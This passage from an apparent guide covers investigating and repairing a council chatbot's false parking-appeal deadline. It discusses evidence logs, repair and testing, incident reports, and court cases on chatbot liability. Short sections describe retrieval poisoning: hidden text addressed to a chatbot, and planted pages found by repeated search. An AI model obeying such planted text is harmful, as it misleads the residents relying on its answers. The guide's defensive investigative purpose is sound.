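The entry for 28 September identifies an account. To connect the account with a person, the council needs its sign-in records, including the device and location, and needs to know whether the password was recently reset and whether anyone else could use the account. An edit from an unfamiliar device at three in the morning would suggest a stolen password. Some accounts belong to software. If this one belongs to a program that imports travel news from a bus company, for example, the investigator would have to continue with the bus company's records.

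Suppose the sign-in records show Officer A's usual computer, and Officer A says they made the edit. They still may not have meant to mislead anyone. The investigator finds an email from that afternoon in which a manager asked for the 14-day lower rate to appear on every parking page. Officer A apparently put the number in the wrong sentence, and Officer C approved it without checking. The removal test would have produced the same 46, 1 and 45 if a thief had made the edit to harm residents.

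Other evidence would have pointed towards an attack. Hidden text or a sentence addressed to a chatbot has no obvious purpose on a parking page. Several pages changed within minutes of each other to give the same false deadline, in wording that matched residents' questions, would also be hard to explain as a mistake, as would an attempt to avoid review. Even then, the investigator should hear from the account's owner before naming them.

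These records are only useful if the people under investigation cannot change them. As soon as a log entry is made, the council should copy it to a separate system where page editors and chatbot administrators cannot alter it.

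## Correcting the fault and testing the correction

The council now knows that a misplaced "14 days" in its parking quick guide caused the wrong answer. An officer can correct the number in a minute, but the false deadline may also be on other pages, in stored answers and in residents' open conversations.

### Seven steps of repair

Staff can begin as soon as they have copied the evidence:

| Step | In the council's case | What remains if staff skip it |
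|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit the harm | Suspend the quick guide as a source, or send questions about appeals to the official page | Residents keep getting the wrong deadline during the repair |
| 2. Remove or restore the document | Change "14 days" back to "28 days" | Every rebuild of the index brings the error back |
| 3. Search for near-copies | Look for the same mistake on other parking pages | Another page supplies the false deadline |
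| 4. Rebuild the affected index entries | Replace the guide's stored passages and their embeddings | The website shows 28 days, but the model still receives 14 |
| 5. Clear stored answers and saved memory | Delete stored answers about appeals and end open conversations | Some residents get the old answer again |
| 6. Close the route by which the text entered | Have approvers check every deadline against the rule in force | The same mistake, or the same attacker, can return |
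| 7. Restore service | Lift the suspension once the tests pass | Residents go without a correct answer |

This order has one exception. If an attacker may still have a working password for an account, the council should lock that account first, or the attacker could undo the correction.

Restoring an old version of a page can cause new errors. The quick guide's first version had the right deadline, but restoring it would also undo Officer B's 5 October correction to the phone number. The officer should change only the deadline.

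Staff should search for copies of the error because the manager had asked for the 14-day lower rate on every parking page, and Officer A may have made the same mistake on others. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, and searching for "14 days" misses "two weeks", so staff can also enter the false sentence as a search query and read the 50 closest passages. After an attack, they should repeat the search each time they remove something, as RAGForensics does, because planted pages that ranked just below the top 50 move up.

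The software can confirm the fourth step by comparing the hash of each indexed passage with the hash of the corrected text. Open conversations need attention because, as Jeripity Venkata found, a model is less likely to follow a document that contradicts its earlier answer. A resident who asks again in the same conversation may therefore still get "14 days".

None of these steps helps people who have already received the wrong deadline. In April 2025 the support chatbot of Cursor, a programming software company, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the rule had spread on Hacker News and Reddit before users saw a co-founder's correction. The council could count the false answers in its log, put a notice on the appeals page, and accept late appeals from residents who relied on the chatbot.

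### Blocking a subject or correcting its source

A block takes effect within minutes, even if nobody knows the cause of the fault. The German cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify used one in 2025. Its directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors without a specialist qualification in plastic surgery. When its chatbot was asked three questions about their qualifications, it gave them three different specialist titles, two of which do not exist.

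After a complaint from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, the company switched the chatbot off. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter to suppress that word in answers. The false answers stopped. But according to the court judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company had advertised that some of its present and former doctors were specialists. The filter would keep the chatbot from confirming this, but could still let through a false claim in other words, such as "qualified plastic surgeon".

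The company never established the cause. It told the court that the wording of the question, faulty training data and missing safeguards could have caused the error, alone or together. It also said that the chatbot had used only the company's website texts and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained no false claim about the directors. The chatbot gave three different titles in three replies, which suggests that the model invented them. If so, it could also invent a doctor's experience or a treatment's success rate, and the filter would not stop that. A fuller repair would include making sure that the search returns each doctor's profile, which was correct, and testing the chatbot with questions about other facts.

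Correcting the source keeps the right answers available, but it takes longer and works only if the fault is in the source. An operator can use a block in the meantime. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If a wrong answer does $H$ times as much harm as no answer, a block reduces the total harm when the error rate $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{1}{H}$$

If a wrong deadline is 50 times as harmful as no answer, blocking the answer makes sense when more than 2% of answers are wrong. The quick guide produced a wrong answer in 46 of 50 runs, so the council should block at once. If the message shown instead links to the official appeals page, the missing answer does less harm, and blocking is worthwhile at even lower error rates.

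A block needs an end date and an owner, or it may become permanent. It should also be narrow. When America.gov began refusing political questions, for whatever reason, The New Republic found that it also refused a question about losing Medicaid coverage, a subject on which people need government information.

### Testing the repair

The council should test five kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example | Right outcome | What a wrong outcome would suggest |
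|---|---|---|---|
| The original question | "How long do I have to appeal a parking fine?" | 28 days | The fault remains |
| Paraphrases | "got a ticket, how long have i got to fight it" | 28 days | The repair depends on the wording |
| Related questions | "How long do I have to pay at the lower rate?" | 14 days | Somebody has "corrected" a figure that was right |
| Questions the chatbot should still answer | "How do I apply for a parking permit?" | An answer from the permits page | A block or filter is too broad |
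| Questions it should decline | "How long do I have to appeal a bus lane fine?" | No deadline, and a statement that the council's pages do not cover this | The model is filling gaps |

The paraphrase comes from the September complaint, so running it also tests whether the earlier repair still works. Each run should start from the question, as in a full replay, and bypass stored answers.

Staff should first run the same questions on a copy of the system that still has the fault. If the original question triggers the failure in most runs there and in none after the repair, the repair probably worked. If it rarely triggers the failure on the faulty copy, the test is too weak to show much.

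Repairs can also fit the test too closely. If staff keep adjusting the system prompt until 20 chosen paraphrases pass, those paraphrases no longer represent what residents will type. The council should withhold some questions from the people making the repair and use them only at the end. Staff can then rerun the whole set as a regression test after every change to the model, prompt, search settings or documents, to check that old faults have not returned.

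### How many clean runs are enough

The $3/n$ rule for replays also applies to tests of a repair. The exact limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate $p$ at which $n$ clean runs would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Wrong answers in 1,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
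| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The council has a particular reason to prefer 300 runs to 60. After the investigator removed the quick guide, one answer in 50 was still wrong, perhaps because of the payment page. If the chatbot still gets 2% of answers wrong, there is about a 30% chance that 60 runs would all be correct, but only a 0.2% chance that 300 would. An officer could also add a sentence to the payment page saying that the 14 days do not apply to appeals.

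One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 7.7% for 60 runs and 1.6% for 300. Staff should not keep discarding failed series and repeating the test until one has no failures. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time would pass a 60-run test more than half the time, so a team that kept trying would soon get a pass.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same wording are not. Suppose the repaired chatbot always fails on 5% of the wordings residents use. If the council tests 10 random wordings 30 times each, it has 300 runs, but there is a 60% chance that the 10 include none of the wordings that fail. It would learn more by running 300 different questions from the log, chosen at random, once each.

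### What a public incident report should contain

The European Commission's draft report template for high-risk AI systems covers the system's identity, the timeline, the severity of the outcome and the steps taken in response, according to the certification company AI CERTs. A public report should also give the evidence for the cause and the test results, so that readers can judge whether the explanation is right.

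| What to publish | In the council's report | What the council can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The false statement and the correct one | "14 days to appeal", when the limit was 28 days | Nothing |
| Extent | Dates of the first and last wrong answer, their number, and how staff counted them | Residents' messages |
| System | Exact model identifier, and dates of changes to the prompt and search settings | Guardrail settings that would help an attacker |
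| Cause and evidence | The edit of 28 September, with 46 wrong answers in 50 runs with the page and 1 in 50 without it | Names and accounts of the officers |
| Repair | Pages corrected, index entries rebuilt, stored answers cleared | Details of any route that is still open |
| Tests | Questions, number of runs and every failure | Questions reserved for future tests |
| Help for residents | How to make a late appeal | Nothing |

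In its letter to the consumer organisation, Aesthetify blamed a "regrettable technical oversight" (in translation), an explanation too vague for readers to check. A council can give more detail and still protect its security. If the cause was a hidden instruction that might work on other chatbots, the council can publish the type of page, the dates, the effect on answers and the test results, and withhold the exact wording until other operators have had time to act.

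The council can also publish a hash of the full evidence file. When it releases the file later, anyone can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. The file should include a long random string so that outsiders cannot recover a short secret by hashing likely guesses. Because a hash does not show that the evidence is true, an independent examiner should read the full file and publish a verdict on whether it supports the findings.

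### Who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian small-claims tribunal in February 2024, is the best-known case. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the reduction.

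An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. The airline later argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to be accurate, and had caused a loss through a statement Moffatt reasonably relied on. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

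The tribunal never learned why the chatbot was wrong, because Air Canada gave no information about how it worked. The airline also hurt its case by relying on contract terms it did not supply. It did not show what the reduced fare would have been either, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. An operator that keeps good records can better dispute a claim, or see early that it should settle.

Later decisions mostly agree with *Moffatt*. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held Aesthetify liable under German unfair-competition law. It rejected the arguments that the chatbot acted autonomously and that customers know such systems make mistakes. The ease of the repair counted against the company because it showed that the company controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the answers before launch. The repair also did not remove the legal risk of repetition, because German law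 usually requires a signed promise backed by a penalty to do that. The court did not decide whether a user's leading question would change the outcome, which is another reason to keep the whole conversation. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Two other German courts ruled similarly on different kinds of system. A Hamburg court held Grok's operator liable for a false claim that an association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). A Munich court held Google liable for AI Overviews that linked two publishers to fraud. ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reports that the judges rejected Google's defence that users could check the linked sources, and that Google planned to appeal.

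The clearest contrary decision comes from China, where a chatbot gave a man the wrong location for a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Sud.ua's *ИИ пообещал пользователю $14000, если его информация окажется фейком* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court found the promise did not bind the developer and the developer's warnings about errors were sufficient. A public body's chatbot has more in common with those of Air Canada and Aesthetify, which were giving information about their own businesses, than with this developer's general assistant.

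DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision as of June. It notes that a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. It also cautions that neither *Moffatt* nor the Hamm ruling comes from a high-level court.

Rivers based the duty of care on a commercial relationship, and the Hamm court applied a law on commercial practices, so neither decision settles whether a council or other public authority must compensate someone who relied on its free advice. The argument that a chatbot is separate from the organisation that runs it looks weak for companies and public authorities alike, but liability for the loss would depend on national law.

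### Reporting duties in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act does not generally require the operator of an ordinary information chatbot to report a wrong answer. Its duties differ by type of system and by who provides it:

| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Status in October 2026 | Does it reach an information chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | The chatbot's provider | In force since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
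| Mark generated text in a machine-readable way (Article 50) | The provider of the system that generates it | In force for systems launched since 2 August; older ones have until 2 December 2026 | Probably |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the chatbot is high-risk |
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | In force | It applies to the model's developer, not the chatbot's operator |

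The first two require disclosure but not a report after a fault. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives their dates and covers the postponement of the high-risk rules, a change made on 27 July 2026 by a law known as the Digital Omnibus.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, delays the first three sections of Chapter III and does not list Article 73 among the delayed provisions. But those sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

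A chatbot that explains parking rules should not be high-risk even then, but one that assesses whether someone qualifies for public benefits probably would be, because the Act lists that use. An operator should therefore recheck the classification before letting an information chatbot make or prepare decisions.

Other laws can still require a report. Under European and British data-protection law, an operator must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A fault that showed one resident another's conversation could trigger that duty, though a wrong parking deadline would not. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that financial companies must also report major computer incidents under a separate EU law. A bank may therefore have to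 report a chatbot failure that a council would not have to report.
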